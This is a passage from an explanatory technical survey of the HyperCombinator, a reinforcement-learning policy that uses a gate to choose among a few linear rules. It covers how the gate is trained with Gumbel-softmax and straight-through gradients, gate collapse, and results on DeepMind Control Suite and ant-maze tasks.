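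The formula alone does not guarantee that a coefficient predicts the effect of a small change in its input. For instance, x³ can be written as x² times x, with x² as the coefficient of x. At x = 2 this coefficient is 4 but the function's slope is 12, so a prediction based on the coefficient would be three times too small. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that an unconstrained model of this kind is no more interpretable than any other deep network. They add a training penalty on the difference between the coefficients and the model's slope, which makes the model almost linear around each input. They tested this on classification tasks, such as recognizing digits and predicting rearrest, but not on control.

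A HyperCombinator doesn't need this penalty. Its coefficients are constant within a region, so they equal the slope of the sum before tanh everywhere except at a border. It also has a fixed number of coefficient lists, whereas a self-explaining network can produce a new one for every input. However, the HyperCombinator's coefficients change abruptly at borders instead of gradually, as a self-explaining network's do.

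A hypernetwork is a network that generates the weights of another network. *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) used the idea mainly to save parameters and to let a network's weights vary over time. In one test, a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters generated the 12,544 weights of one layer in an image classifier. The classifier recognized 99.24 percent of handwritten digits, compared with 99.28 percent for a conventionally trained one.

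Wabartha and Pineau note that the HyperCombinator fits this definition, since its gate and table together supply the coefficients of a linear policy. It is readable because the table is short. *Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data* (2023) doesn't have this restriction, and its hypernetwork generates a separate linear model for each row of a data table. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) continues this line of work. A separate model is useful for understanding a single prediction, such as a medical diagnosis. But a robot that acts 1,000 times per episode would produce up to 1,000 such models, the same problem as with the SAC agent and its 950 linear functions.

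### Jumps at the borders

A HyperCombinator's action can jump when the state crosses the border between two rules' regions. If the border between rules 1 and 3 of the worked example runs through the state (0.2, −0.4), a tiny change in a feature can move the sum from 0.7 to 0.3 and cut the motor command from 0.60 to 0.29. A ReLU network's action doesn't jump at a border, because the unit that switches on or off there has an output of exactly zero, so the neighboring rules give the same action.

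The shared bias cancels when one rule is subtracted from the other, so the size of the jump before tanh is

|(θ₃ − θ₁) · x| = |−2 × 0.2 − 2 × (−0.4)| = 0.4

These two rules agree only in states where the features add up to zero. A border along that line would cause no jump, but the design doesn't require the gate to put it there. The jumps shrink as all the features approach zero, where all the rules agree.

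Jumps could cause problems if a robot stays near a border and alternates between two commands. *RPG* (2026), on controlling fighting humanoid robots, warns that rapid fluctuation between experts can make motion discontinuous or unstable. Its gate blends the outputs of several expert networks, with separate weights for the upper and lower body, and training penalizes abrupt changes in the weights. In 2018, Akrour and colleagues chose linear rules over constant actions partly because an agent that holds one action throughout each region may move jerkily when it enters the next.

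Wabartha and Pineau found no stability problem in practice, and they tested how well their agents recover from a disturbance. They let trained agents run normally on the Cheetah run task for 100 steps, replaced the next 100 actions with random ones, and then returned control to the agent for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. They did this ten times for each of ten training runs of HC8, HC64 and SAC, giving 100 measurements for each, and compared the returns with those of undisturbed episodes. The HyperCombinator agents lost no more return than SAC. In the plotted example, the agent went back to the cycle of rules it had been repeating before the disturbance.

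The result suggests that hard switching doesn't make an agent worse at recovering from unusual postures. However, SAC may not be a demanding standard, since Rajeswaran and colleagues found that neural policies trained from a narrow range of starting positions can also fail after a push. Wabartha and Pineau suggest that more varied starting positions could make their agents more robust too. The test also measured only return, which falls if the cheetah slows down but not if its motor commands become rougher. On a physical robot, sudden changes in torque could cause vibration or wear even if it runs just as fast.

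## Training a gate that makes discrete choices

The gate's strict choice between rules keeps a HyperCombinator readable, but it also blocks the usual way of training a neural network. Normally, backpropagation computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, and the optimizer adjusts the weights accordingly. Wabartha and Pineau get around this by letting the gate choose strictly but computing the gradient as if it had blended the rules.

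### Why a strict choice has no gradient

In the earlier worked example, the gate's outputs were 0.69, 0 and 1.95, so rule 3 acted. If training raises the first output to 0.70, the one-hot vector is still (0, 0, 1) and the action is the same. The derivative of the action with respect to that output is therefore zero. The vector stays the same until the first output passes 1.95, when it jumps to (1, 0, 0). *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) points out that the derivative of such a choice is zero everywhere except at the switching points, where it is undefined.

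Backpropagation computes each weight's gradient by multiplying derivatives along the path from the loss back to that weight. The gate's discrete choice has a derivative of zero, so the gate's weights get no gradient and would keep their random starting values. The coefficients of the selected rule can still be trained, because their path to the loss doesn't pass through the choice. The agent would therefore end up with rules fitted to an arbitrary partition of the states.

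### Drawing a choice with Gumbel noise

If the gate chooses a rule at random, the expected return changes smoothly with the gate's weights, because a small change in the weights shifts each rule's probability only slightly. The gate outputs a number zₖ, called a logit, for each rule k. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where the sum runs over all the rules. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

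The Gumbel-max trick samples a rule from these probabilities. For each rule k, the program draws uₖ uniformly between 0 and 1, computes the noise nₖ = −log(−log uₖ), and adds it to the rule's logit. It then picks the rule with the highest sum.

A short derivation shows why this works. The quantity tₖ = −log uₖ behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens once per second on average. Substituting it gives

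zₖ + nₖ = zₖ − log tₖ = −log(tₖ / exp(zₖ))

so the highest sum belongs to the rule with the shortest time tₖ / exp(zₖ). Dividing a waiting time by exp(zₖ) makes its event happen exp(zₖ) times as often. The draw is therefore a race between independent events with rates exp(z₁), exp(z₂) and so on. If S is the total of these rates, the probability density of event k happening at time t, before any of the others, is exp(zₖ) × exp(−St). Adding this up over all times gives exp(zₖ) / S, which is the softmax probability. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the rates are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and rule 1 wins 7.39 / 11.11, or 67 percent, of the races.

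All the randomness now comes from the noise, which does not depend on the gate's weights. Once the program has drawn the noise, the choice is an ordinary function of the logits, but it is still flat. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison's team independently replaced the final step, picking the highest sum, with a softmax:

yₖ = exp((zₖ + nₖ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + nⱼ) / τ)

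The resulting soft weights add up to 1 and change smoothly with the logits. As the temperature τ approaches zero, the weights approach a one-hot vector, and as τ grows, they approach equal values.

Suppose the noise for logits (2, 1, 0) is (0.1, 1.5, −0.3). The sums are 2.1, 2.5 and −0.3, so the draw selects option 2, although option 1 has the highest logit. The soft weights are about (0.39, 0.58, 0.04) at temperature 1 and (0.36, 0.38, 0.26) at temperature 7. Dividing the sums by the temperature doesn't change their order, so this draw selects option 2 at any temperature.

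An agent could use soft weights during training and switch to strict choices afterwards. But Maddison and colleagues warn that a network trained this way may come to rely on blends and perform worse without them. As a cautious guideline, they suggest keeping the temperature at or below 1/(n − 1) for n options, which would be 0.14 for eight rules and 0.016 for 64. The agent would also act through unlisted mixtures of rules while it trains with soft weights.

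### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator keeps the discrete choice in the forward pass, which computes the action, and uses a smooth substitute in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) compared this estimator with other ways to train networks whose units switch on or off. They wanted to save computation by skipping most of the network for any given input. Wabartha and Pineau use a version from Jang's team that combines the estimator with Gumbel noise.

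It takes one line of code. If d is the one-hot vector and y the list of soft weights, the program computes

d + y − copy(y)

where copy(y) has the same value as y but lets no gradient through. The last two terms cancel, so the policy receives exactly d. In the backward pass, d and the copy contribute nothing, and the gradient flows through y.

To see the effect on the gate, take the three rules from the earlier example, whose sums before tanh were 0.3, −0.1 and 0.7. The noise selected rule 2, so the policy outputs −0.1. Suppose that, according to the critic, a slightly higher sum would be better, at a rate of 1 unit of value per unit of the sum. The gradient for logit k is then

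yₖ × (sₖ − s̄) / τ

where sₖ is the rule's own sum and s̄ is the average of all the sums, weighted by y.

| Rule | Sum before tanh | Gradient at temperature 1 | Gradient at temperature 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.084 | 0.003 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.106 | −0.019 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.022 | 0.016 |

At either temperature, training lowers rule 2's logit and raises the other two. Rule 3 would increase the sum the most, but at temperature 1 the gradient for its logit is only about a quarter of rule 1's, because rule 3's soft weight is just 0.04. At temperature 7, it is about six times rule 1's. A high temperature thus makes the gradient smaller overall but shifts a larger share of it to rules that the gate is currently unlikely to choose.

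### Why the gradient is biased

A gradient estimator is biased if its average over many draws differs from the true gradient. The straight-through estimator is biased because it uses the slope at the starting point to estimate the effect of switching from one rule to another.

Suppose two rules output actions of −0.5 and 0.5, and the value of an action a is −a². Both actions have a value of −0.25, so switching between them changes nothing. When the second rule acts, the slope of the value at 0.5 is −1, and switching to the first rule would change the action by −1. The estimator multiplies these numbers and predicts that switching would raise the value by 1. It predicts the same gain for a switch in the other direction. If the gate chooses one rule more often than the other, these errors don't cancel, and on average they push the gate toward using both rules equally. An equal blend of the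 two rules would output 0, which has a higher value, but a hard gate can't produce a blend.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* that, in general, the basic straight-through estimator without Gumbel noise replaces the true difference in value between two options, on average, with the slope times the distance between them. Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026) note in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* that this replacement is exact if the value is a linear function of the one-hot vector. A HyperCombinator's sum before tanh is linear in that vector, but tanh and the critic are nonlinear, so the gradient estimate is still biased.

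Gumbel noise adds another error. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, finds that the bias depends on the mismatch between the hard vector in the forward pass and the soft one in the backward pass. The average soft weights also differ from the gate's actual probabilities. In the example with three options, the weights at temperature 7 are much farther from (0, 1, 0) than those at temperature 1, so the bias can be larger.

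The bias does the most harm when a blend is meaningless. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) raises this problem for objectives defined only for discrete outputs. The problem is less severe with a robot's critic because it can estimate the value of any motor command, including one that none of the rules would produce.

### Accurate gradients or steady ones

A lower temperature reduces the bias but makes the gradient vary more from draw to draw. With two rules, the derivative of a soft weight with respect to its own logit is y(1 − y) / τ. At temperature 0.1, this is 2.5 when the two noisy sums are equal, but only about 0.0005 when they differ by 1, so most draws contribute almost nothing to the gradient and a few contribute a great deal. At temperature 7, the derivative is about 0.036 in both cases.

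*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off and shows that estimates at temperature 0.1 are close to the exact gradient on average. This accuracy on average is of limited use because an optimizer uses only one noisy estimate at a time. Jang and colleagues therefore recommend starting at a high temperature and gradually lowering it, although they found a constant temperature of 1 sufficient on one of their tasks. The HyperCombinator uses a constant temperature.

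### The actor update

The HyperCombinator trains inside SAC with few changes. After each time step, the algorithm draws 1,024 stored steps at random, updates the critics, and updates the actor as follows:

1. The gate computes its logits for each of the 1,024 states, adds Gumbel noise and selects the rule with the highest sum.
2. The algorithm draws an action from the bell curve around the selected rule's output, as it does whenever the agent acts during training.
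3. Two critics estimate the value of the resulting action, and the algorithm keeps the lower estimate. This guards against overestimates, which the actor would otherwise learn to exploit.
4. The algorithm computes the loss and sends its gradient back through the critic to the action. From there, it reaches the selected rule's coefficients directly and the gate's weights through the soft weights.
5. The optimizer changes the actor's weights, leaving the critics as they are. SAC then adjusts α, the weight of its randomness bonus.

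The loss is

L = average of [α log π(a | x) − min(Q₁(x, a), Q₂(x, a))] − λH(d̄)

The average is over the 1,024 states. The term α log π(a | x) is SAC's randomness bonus, written as a penalty on predictable actions. Q₁ and Q₂ are the critics' estimates, and the loss subtracts the lower one, so better actions reduce the loss. The last term is the only addition to SAC's actor loss, and it rewards the gate for using a variety of rules. In this term, d̄ is the average of the one-hot vectors in the batch, H is its entropy, and λ is 0.001 for robot control.

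The randomness bonus doesn't reward the gate for selecting other rules. It can widen the bell curve around the rule that the gate has already selected, because that curve is what the density π(a | x) describes.

Wabartha and Pineau add Gumbel noise only in the actor update. When the agent acts, in training or evaluation, the gate picks the rule with the highest logit. The same state therefore leads to the same rule until the next update, which makes behavior more consistent within an episode.

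The agent's behavior therefore differs from what the actor update optimizes. In a state with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the agent always uses rule 1, but the actor update selects rule 2 or rule 3 in about a third of its draws. The gate can thus learn about other rules without trying them on the robot, but this learning depends on the critic's estimates for actions the agent may rarely have taken in that state. If the critic overestimates such an action, the gate may switch to the wrong rule, and the error becomes apparent only after the agent has tried the action.

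### Gate collapse

Wabartha and Pineau warn that the gate can end up sending every state to the same rule, which makes the policy linear no matter how many rules it has.

The danger arises partly because only the selected rule affects the action, so only its coefficients improve. If one rule happens to do better early in training, the gate selects it more often, it improves further, and the others fall behind. The gate also becomes harder to change. When one of two noisy sums is 10 higher than the other, the losing rule's soft weight at temperature 1 is about 0.00005, and almost no gradient reaches the gate.

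In 2013, Bengio and colleagues warned of a related problem. Some on/off units in a network might "die", because a unit that is almost always off rarely receives a gradient that could turn it back on. They proposed shifting each unit's constant until the unit was active for a target share of the time.

The choice of estimator can make a difference. *GeoMotionGPT* (2026) presents a system that translates human motion into a vocabulary of 512 codes, again with Gumbel noise only in training. Removing only the straight-through step left 323 of the codes unused and raised the reconstruction error from 0.36 to 0.99.

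Wabartha and Pineau use three remedies for collapse, one of which is a higher temperature. With the same gap of 10 between two sums, the losing rule's soft weight rises from 0.00005 to 0.19 at temperature 7, so the gate can still learn that this rule would have been better. In the standard formula, the temperature doesn't change which rule wins a draw. It can change the choices only indirectly, through the gradients that shape the logits, although the researchers describe the effect as making the gate less certain.

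Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights in the gate's last layer. Smaller weights produce smaller logits, so the noise can more easily change which rule the gate selects. For example, halving the logits (2, 1, 0) changes the probabilities from (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) to (0.51, 0.31, 0.19), so the actor update samples rule 3 about twice as often.

The remaining remedy is the entropy bonus in the loss. The entropy of a list of shares p₁, p₂ and so on is

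H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy of the gate's shares is zero when one share is 1, and highest when all the shares are equal. It matters whether one measures the entropy for a single choice or for the batch average. The table compares three possible gates, each with eight rules.

| What the gate does | Entropy of a single choice | Entropy of the batch average |
|---|---|---|
| Selects rule 6 in every state | 0 | 0 |
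| Is certain in every state, and uses each rule in an eighth of the states | 0 | 2.08 |
| Gives all rules equal probability in every state | 2.08 | 2.08 |

A useful gate is decisive in each state but uses the whole list, like the one in the middle row. A bonus for the entropy of single choices would favor the undecided gate in the bottom row. A bonus for the entropy of the batch average is the same for the middle and bottom rows, so it discourages collapse without discouraging decisiveness. It doesn't encourage decisiveness either, so the gate has to learn that from the critic.

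The bonus is also weak. For eight rules, it can reduce the loss by at most 0.001 × 2.08, or about 0.002. By comparison, a cheetah that receives a reward of 0.8 per step has a discounted return of about 80 if γ is 0.99. The bonus probably matters mainly in states where the critic's values for the rules are almost equal.

SMOSE faces the same risk of collapse and counters it with balancing losses of its own.

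### Settings for robots and mazes

Wabartha and Pineau needed much stronger remedies when their simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze as well as walk.

| Setting | Robot control | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers in the gate | Three of 1,024 units | Three of 64 units |
| Temperature | 1 | 7 |
| Weight of the entropy bonus | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Weight decay on the gate's last layer | None | 0.0001 |
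| Actor's learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The researchers tuned the settings for the control tasks on Cheetah run alone, varying the gate's size and the weight of the entropy bonus, and used the same settings for every control task. For the mazes, they also varied the temperature and the weight decay. They tuned on two of the four mazes, including a harder one because settings that worked on the simple U-shaped maze did not always work on others.

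In both kinds of task, they observed that larger gates usually need stronger regularization, such as these three remedies. The largest gate they tried failed in the mazes, and they suggest that even stronger regularization might have made it work. But the control agents used the same large gate with the mildest settings in the table, so the amount of regularization a gate needs must also depend on the task. Since the two columns differ in the task, the training algorithm and every setting shown, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

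The temperature sweep is more informative because it changes only one thing. The researchers trained HC64, the version with 64 rules, on the U-shaped maze at temperatures of 0.5, 0.66, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10, with ten runs at each. At low temperatures the agents failed to solve the maze. Performance generally improved as the temperature rose, except at 10. The learning curves were noisy at every temperature.

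Lower temperatures have worked better on other problems. When Liu and colleagues trained networks to generate images of handwritten digits, the straight-through Gumbel-softmax worked best at temperatures of 1 or below. Those networks learn from a fixed set of images, while a maze agent that neglects most of its rules early on may never reach the goal and so never collect the data that would correct it. For the maze agent, spreading the gradient across all 64 rules could be worth some bias, although at temperature 10 the bias may have begun to outweigh the benefit. This explanation fits the sweep, but one maze and one size of agent are too little to confirm it.

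Even with these remedies, training is also less steady than it is for an ordinary network. On the control tasks, the HyperCombinator's returns varied more between runs than SAC's, and Wabartha and Pineau attribute the extra variation to the Gumbel-softmax layer.

### Policy gradients and exact sums

The gate doesn't have to learn through soft weights. It can treat the choice of rule as an action and learn from the outcome, as Akrour and colleagues did in 2018 with PPO. This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE. It changes the logit of rule k in proportion to

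A × (dₖ − pₖ)

where dₖ is 1 for the rule that acted and 0 for the others, pₖ is the rule's probability, and A is how much better the outcome was than expected. If rule 2 acts in the state with logits (2, 1, 0) and the outcome is better than expected by 1, the changes are proportional to (−0.67, 0.76, −0.09).

This estimator is unbiased and needs no slope from the critic. But it uses only the result of the rule that acted, so in this example it lowers the logit of rule 1 without any information about what rule 1 would have done. The errors cancel over many draws, but individual updates vary widely, and Jang and colleagues note that the variance grows with the number of options.

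"Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax" compares the estimators on images of handwritten digits, using networks that make 20 ten-way choices per layer. When the networks had to predict the lower half of a digit from the upper half, the score-function estimator had an error of 73.1, compared with 59.7 for the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. When they had to generate whole digits, the errors were closer, at 110.6 for the score-function estimator and 107.8 for the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. MuProp, a score-function method that subtracts a better estimate of the expected outcome, did slightly better than both on that task, with an error of 107.0. Policy gradients can therefore compete if the estimate of the expected outcome is good, and in an actor-critic algorithm the critic can supply that estimate.

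A gate with few rules has another option, which is to try all of them. The exact gradient of the expected value is

Σₖ Q(x, aₖ) × (gradient of pₖ)

where aₖ is the action that rule k would produce. Maddison and colleagues write that summing over all the choices is always better when it is affordable. It usually isn't. A network that makes several choices at once needs a term for every combination, so even four choices with eight options each require 4,096 terms. A HyperCombinator makes only one choice per state. HC8 would need eight evaluations by the critic instead of one, or 8,192 for a batch of 1,024 states, which a modern processor could handle. HC64 would need 65,536.

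The exact sum would remove the bias and noise of drawing a rule at random. It wouldn't prevent collapse, because a rule with a probability near zero would still contribute almost nothing to the gradient. It would also depend more on the critic, which would have to be accurate about every rule's action in every state.

### Estimators with less bias

Liu and colleagues proposed ReinMax to improve the straight-through estimator. It estimates the gain from switching between two options using the average of the slopes at both. In the example with actions of −0.5 and 0.5, the slopes are 1 and −1, so the predicted gain is zero, which is correct. ReinMax gives this result on average without having to evaluate both options, and it adds almost no computing time. Its gradient is exact when the value is a quadratic function of the choice.

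ReinMax reduces bias but makes the gradient estimates noisier. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) measured the standard deviation of these estimates in a small image-generating network and found 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the basic straight-through estimator. They developed two variants, ReinMax-Rao and ReinMax-CV, which reduce the noise but bring back some of the bias. Both average over extra random draws, which makes an estimator about three times slower.

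The variants were only slightly better than ReinMax. With 64 options per choice, the same as the number of rules in HC64, ReinMax-Rao reached a training error of 100.2, compared with 101.1 for ReinMax and 103.9 for the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. Wang and Bui conclude that steady but biased estimators suit complex problems with many options, while accurate but noisy ones suit simpler problems.

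REDGE, by Gourevitch and colleagues, reaches a choice by gradually removing noise, as image-generating diffusion models do. The basic straight-through estimator and ReinMax are both special cases of REDGE with a single step. In their experiments, REDGE usually matched or outperformed earlier estimators.

None of the three papers' experiments involved a gated policy. Liu's team used artificial optimization problems, image generation, structured prediction and the automatic design of neural networks. Wang and Bui used only image generation with handwritten digits. The REDGE experiments used artificial optimization problems, models with hidden discrete variables, and diffusion models steered toward a reward. In all these settings, the function that scores a choice is either fixed or trained on a fixed dataset. But a robot's critic changes as the robot learns, and the robot's choices determine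 what data the critic is trained on next.

The temperature sweep gives some indication of which estimator to try first on a gate. Higher temperatures increase the bias and reduce the noise, and up to a point they helped in the U-shaped maze. If noise was the main obstacle there, the variants by Wang and Bui would be more promising than ReinMax. But higher temperatures also counteract collapse, and the sweep cannot separate the two effects.

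## Performance on robot control and maze tasks

Restricting an agent to a few linear rules could lower its return even if the gate trains well. Wabartha and Pineau tested for this on control tasks with simulated robots and on mazes that a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through. On most of the control tasks, agents with 8 or 64 rules scored almost as high as SAC with an ordinary neural-network actor. In the mazes, the agents with linear rules learned more slowly than the neural-network agent and failed more often.

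### Scores on 23 control tasks

The control tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite. In every task, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return can't exceed 1,000. Researchers usually divide the return by 1,000. The robots in the suite range from a pendulum with three features and one motor to a dog with 223 features and 38 motors.

Wabartha and Pineau trained HC8, HC64 and SAC on 23 tasks for one million steps each. They used ten random seeds per agent and task, for a total of 690 runs and about 173 days of GPU time. Every 10,000 steps, they tested the agent over ten episodes without exploration noise.

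The combined result for each agent is an interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For example, if eight runs score 0.02, 0.10, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.92, 0.98 and 0.99, their ordinary mean is 0.68 because two failed runs pull it down. The interquartile mean uses only the middle four scores and is 0.83. Each agent has 230 scores, so its interquartile mean averages roughly the middle 115.

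| Agent | Interquartile mean | 95% confidence interval | Tasks with a score at most 3% below SAC's |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC8 | 0.81 | 0.78 to 0.83 | 57% |
| HC64 | 0.85 | 0.83 to 0.87 | 78% |
| SAC | 0.87 | 0.86 to 0.88 | – |

HC8 scored about 7 percent below SAC overall, and HC64 about 2 percent below. The intervals for HC8 and SAC don't overlap, so that difference is unlikely to be due to the choice of random seeds. The intervals for HC64 and SAC overlap, so their performance may differ slightly or not at all.

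The interquartile mean leaves out the bottom quarter of scores, so lowering one of them to zero would not change it. The last column of the table counts every task. It implies that HC8 fell more than 3 percent short of SAC on ten of the 23 tasks, and HC64 on five. HC64 came closest to SAC on the tasks where SAC did well, scoring at least 0.8.

The researchers tuned the HyperCombinator on Cheetah run but used a public implementation's default settings for SAC, so HC8's lead on that task may be partly due to tuning. The other 22 tasks are better evidence of how the design performs on a new robot.

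### Longer training

One million steps is a short training run for a robot that is hard to control, so Wabartha and Pineau trained the same three agents for five million steps on Cheetah run and on three tasks in which a simulated humanoid has to stand, walk or run.

| Task | Agents that led SAC | Approximate period of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | HC8 and HC64 | First million steps |
| Humanoid stand | HC8 and HC64 | One to three million steps |
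| Humanoid walk | HC64 only | One to three million steps |
| Humanoid run | HC8 and HC64 | One to three million steps |

The lead was largest on Humanoid stand, where both HyperCombinator agents reached their final level several million steps before SAC. By the end of training, SAC had matched or passed them on all four tasks.

An agent is more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given score. Wabartha and Pineau attribute the early leads in sample efficiency to the reuse of rules. In an update on 1,024 stored states, each of HC8's rules has to fit 128 states on average, so an improvement found in one posture immediately applies in many others. Sharing rules hurts later in training, when one rule has to cover postures whose best torques differ slightly.

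This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately from other differences between the HyperCombinator and the SAC baseline. The HyperCombinator also has a separate network for exploration noise, and its gate has three hidden layers where SAC's actor has two. Training SAC with a separate noise network and a third hidden layer in its actor would show whether those changes account for part of the early lead.

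The humanoid results also show that a short list of rules can still be a lot to read. The humanoid has 67 features and 24 motors, so one rule has 1,608 coefficients. HC8 has 12,864 coefficients, and HC64 has 102,912.

### How many rules are enough

HC8 and HC64 cover only two rule counts. To see how the score depends on the number of rules, Wabartha and Pineau trained agents with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 rules for 2.5 million steps each on Walker walk, a task in which a two-legged robot has to walk.

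Even the agent with four rules averaged a return of more than 900 out of 1,000. Returns tended to rise with the number of rules and approached SAC's at 128 rules, but fell at 256.

More rules allow a finer policy, since each can specialize in a smaller part of the state space. But the gate has more options, and the researchers suggest that learning to chain so many rules together may be difficult. Each rule also gets less data. In a batch of 1,024 states, each rule handles 256 states on average if there are four rules, but only four states if there are 256 rules. Akrour and colleagues saw a similar slowdown in 2018 when they gave their mixture many more rules than the robot had motors.

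Adding rules makes the policy harder to read and eventually lowers its performance. The best number of rules probably varies by task, however, and Walker walk is an easy one. Several recent neural agents average between 975 and 981 on it after one million steps, which leaves little room to distinguish a good policy from an excellent one. On a humanoid task, the best number might be much larger.

### The maze tasks

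In the maze tasks, the simulated robot is a four-legged "ant" with a radius of about 0.75 units. Its input features include its position, orientation and joint angles, and the velocities of all of these. It also receives a goal, but no information about the walls. The four mazes are shaped like the letters U, S, Π and ω. The U-shaped maze measures 7.5 by 18 units, the S-shaped one 12 by 12, and the other two 16 by 16.

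The reward is −1 at every step until the ant comes within 0.5 units of the goal. Such a reward is called sparse, because it gives no hint of whether a step went in the right direction. If the goal is n steps away, the discounted return is

V = −(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = −(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, moving from 10 steps from the goal to 9 raises this value by 0.91. Moving from 300 steps to 299 raises it by only 0.05, which the critic's errors can easily hide. The agent therefore gets a clear signal near the goal and almost none at the far end of the maze.

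Chane-Sane, Schmid and Laptev (2021), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Subgoals*, addressed this problem with an algorithm called RIS. It rests on the idea that an action that takes the ant toward a point halfway along the route is usually also a good action for reaching the goal. During training, RIS adds three steps to an ordinary actor-critic algorithm:

1. A second neural network proposes a subgoal m between the current state x and the goal g. It learns to make the larger of |V(x, m)| and |V(m, g)| as small as possible, where V(x, m) is the critic's value for traveling from x to m.
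2. A slowly updated copy of the actor computes what it would do in state x if m were the goal.
3. The actor's update rewards actions that the critic rates highly for reaching g, and penalizes the actor for departing from the copy's answer.

The first step trains the network to favor midpoints as subgoals. Suppose the goal is 300 steps away. A subgoal 50 steps along the route leaves 250 steps, and the larger of the two values is 91.9. At the halfway point both values are 77.9, and the network learns to prefer this lower maximum. The critic measures distance in steps the ant must take, so the midpoint lies along the corridor and not on the other side of a wall.

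RIS also learns from failed episodes by relabeling many stored steps with a different goal, often a place the ant reached later in the same episode. A failed attempt at one goal then becomes a successful example for another. After training, the actor runs alone, without subgoals.

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained their agents on random pairs of starting points and goals, then tested them on the most distant pairs. SAC learned to reach nearby goals but failed these tests in all four mazes. RIS often passed them after fewer than 500,000 steps. A neural-network actor therefore needs a suitable training algorithm to solve the mazes.

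### Maze results for HC8, HC16 and HC64

Wabartha and Pineau replaced the actor in RIS and its slowly updated copy with HyperCombinators of 8, 16 or 64 rules. They left the critics and the network that proposes subgoals unchanged. Each agent had at most 600 steps to reach the goal, and the researchers again used ten random seeds.

HC64 performed well in all four mazes. Its results were stable in the U and S mazes but varied more between runs in the Π and ω mazes, as did those of the original RIS. HC16 solved the U and S mazes most of the time, and HC8 solved only the U maze. All the HC versions needed more experience than RIS with its usual network, and they failed more often overall.

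The table gives the number of steps each agent took to reach the goal after different amounts of training.

| Agent and maze | 0.5 million steps | 1 million | 1.5 million | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC8, U-shaped | Failed | 408 | 314 | 255 |
| HC64, U-shaped | 410 | 327 | 295 | 252 |
| HC64, ω-shaped | Failed | Failed | 481 | 354 |
| HC16, Π-shaped | Failed | Failed | 319 | Failed |

These are single examples, so they don't establish how often each outcome occurs. They show that an agent with eight rules can become as fast as one with 64, at least in the simplest maze. In the last row, the agent learned to solve the maze and then lost the ability.

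Part of the gap to RIS may come from the smaller training batches rather than the linear rules. Memory limits forced the researchers to train the HyperCombinator on batches of 1,024 states, while RIS used 2,048. They confirmed that RIS does better with the larger batch, so the HyperCombinator might have too. They partly compensated by tuning the HyperCombinator's settings, including a penalty for departing from the copy's output that was three times as strong as in RIS.

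### Why planning and leg control together are difficult

Wabartha and Pineau suggest that the mazes are harder because the ant has to navigate as well as control its legs. On the control suite, the right torques depend mainly on the robot's posture and speed. In a maze, the same posture can require different torques depending on which corridor the ant is in and where the goal is.

A single linear rule can't steer the ant through a maze well. It can include a coefficient for the ant's position, but the effect of that coefficient grows steadily along the corridor, whereas the ant has to change direction at a corner. The gate therefore has to choose rules based on the ant's position in the maze as well as the phase of its stride.

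This can quickly use up a short list of rules. Suppose walking takes four rules, one for each phase of the stride, and a U-shaped route has three headings. Separate rules for each heading would require 12, more than HC8 has. If the ant instead uses the same four rules to walk in any direction and another four to turn, eight are enough. One HC8 agent that solved the U-shaped maze did divide its rules between walking and turning. Under this scheme, a route with more turns needs no additional rules, but the gate has to time more switches correctly.

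The results suggest that finding such a scheme is harder than representing it. HC8, HC16 and HC64 all reached the goal in at least one of their ten runs, so success is possible even with few rules. The training method could make the search harder, because the advice for reaching a subgoal comes from a copy of the same gated policy. If the gate divides the states poorly, the advice will be poor too. The gate was also much smaller than in the control tasks.

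A hierarchical agent avoids some of this difficulty by using separate policies for navigation and leg control. *From Connectivity to Rewards* (2026) reports success rates of 0.77 to 0.93 for two hierarchical methods in a U-shaped ant maze, and 0.75 to 0.81 in a W-shaped one. The mazes and rewards may differ from those used with RIS, so the rates can't be used to rank the methods. But this split could suit a gated linear policy, which would then only have to move the ant toward a nearby target.

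### How current agents score

SAC dates from 2018, and newer agents perform far better on the hardest tasks in the control suite. In *WIMLE*, Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026) compared several of them after one million steps. The WIMLE agent learns a model of the robot's physics and trains partly on simulated experience, giving less weight to uncertain predictions. SimbaV2, from 2025, tightly constrains the size of the networks' weights and internal signals so that larger networks train stably.

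| Agent | Interquartile mean on 16 control tasks | On the seven humanoid and dog tasks among them |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.326 | 0.069 |
| SimbaV2 | 0.845 | 0.808 |
| WIMLE | 0.871 | 0.897 |

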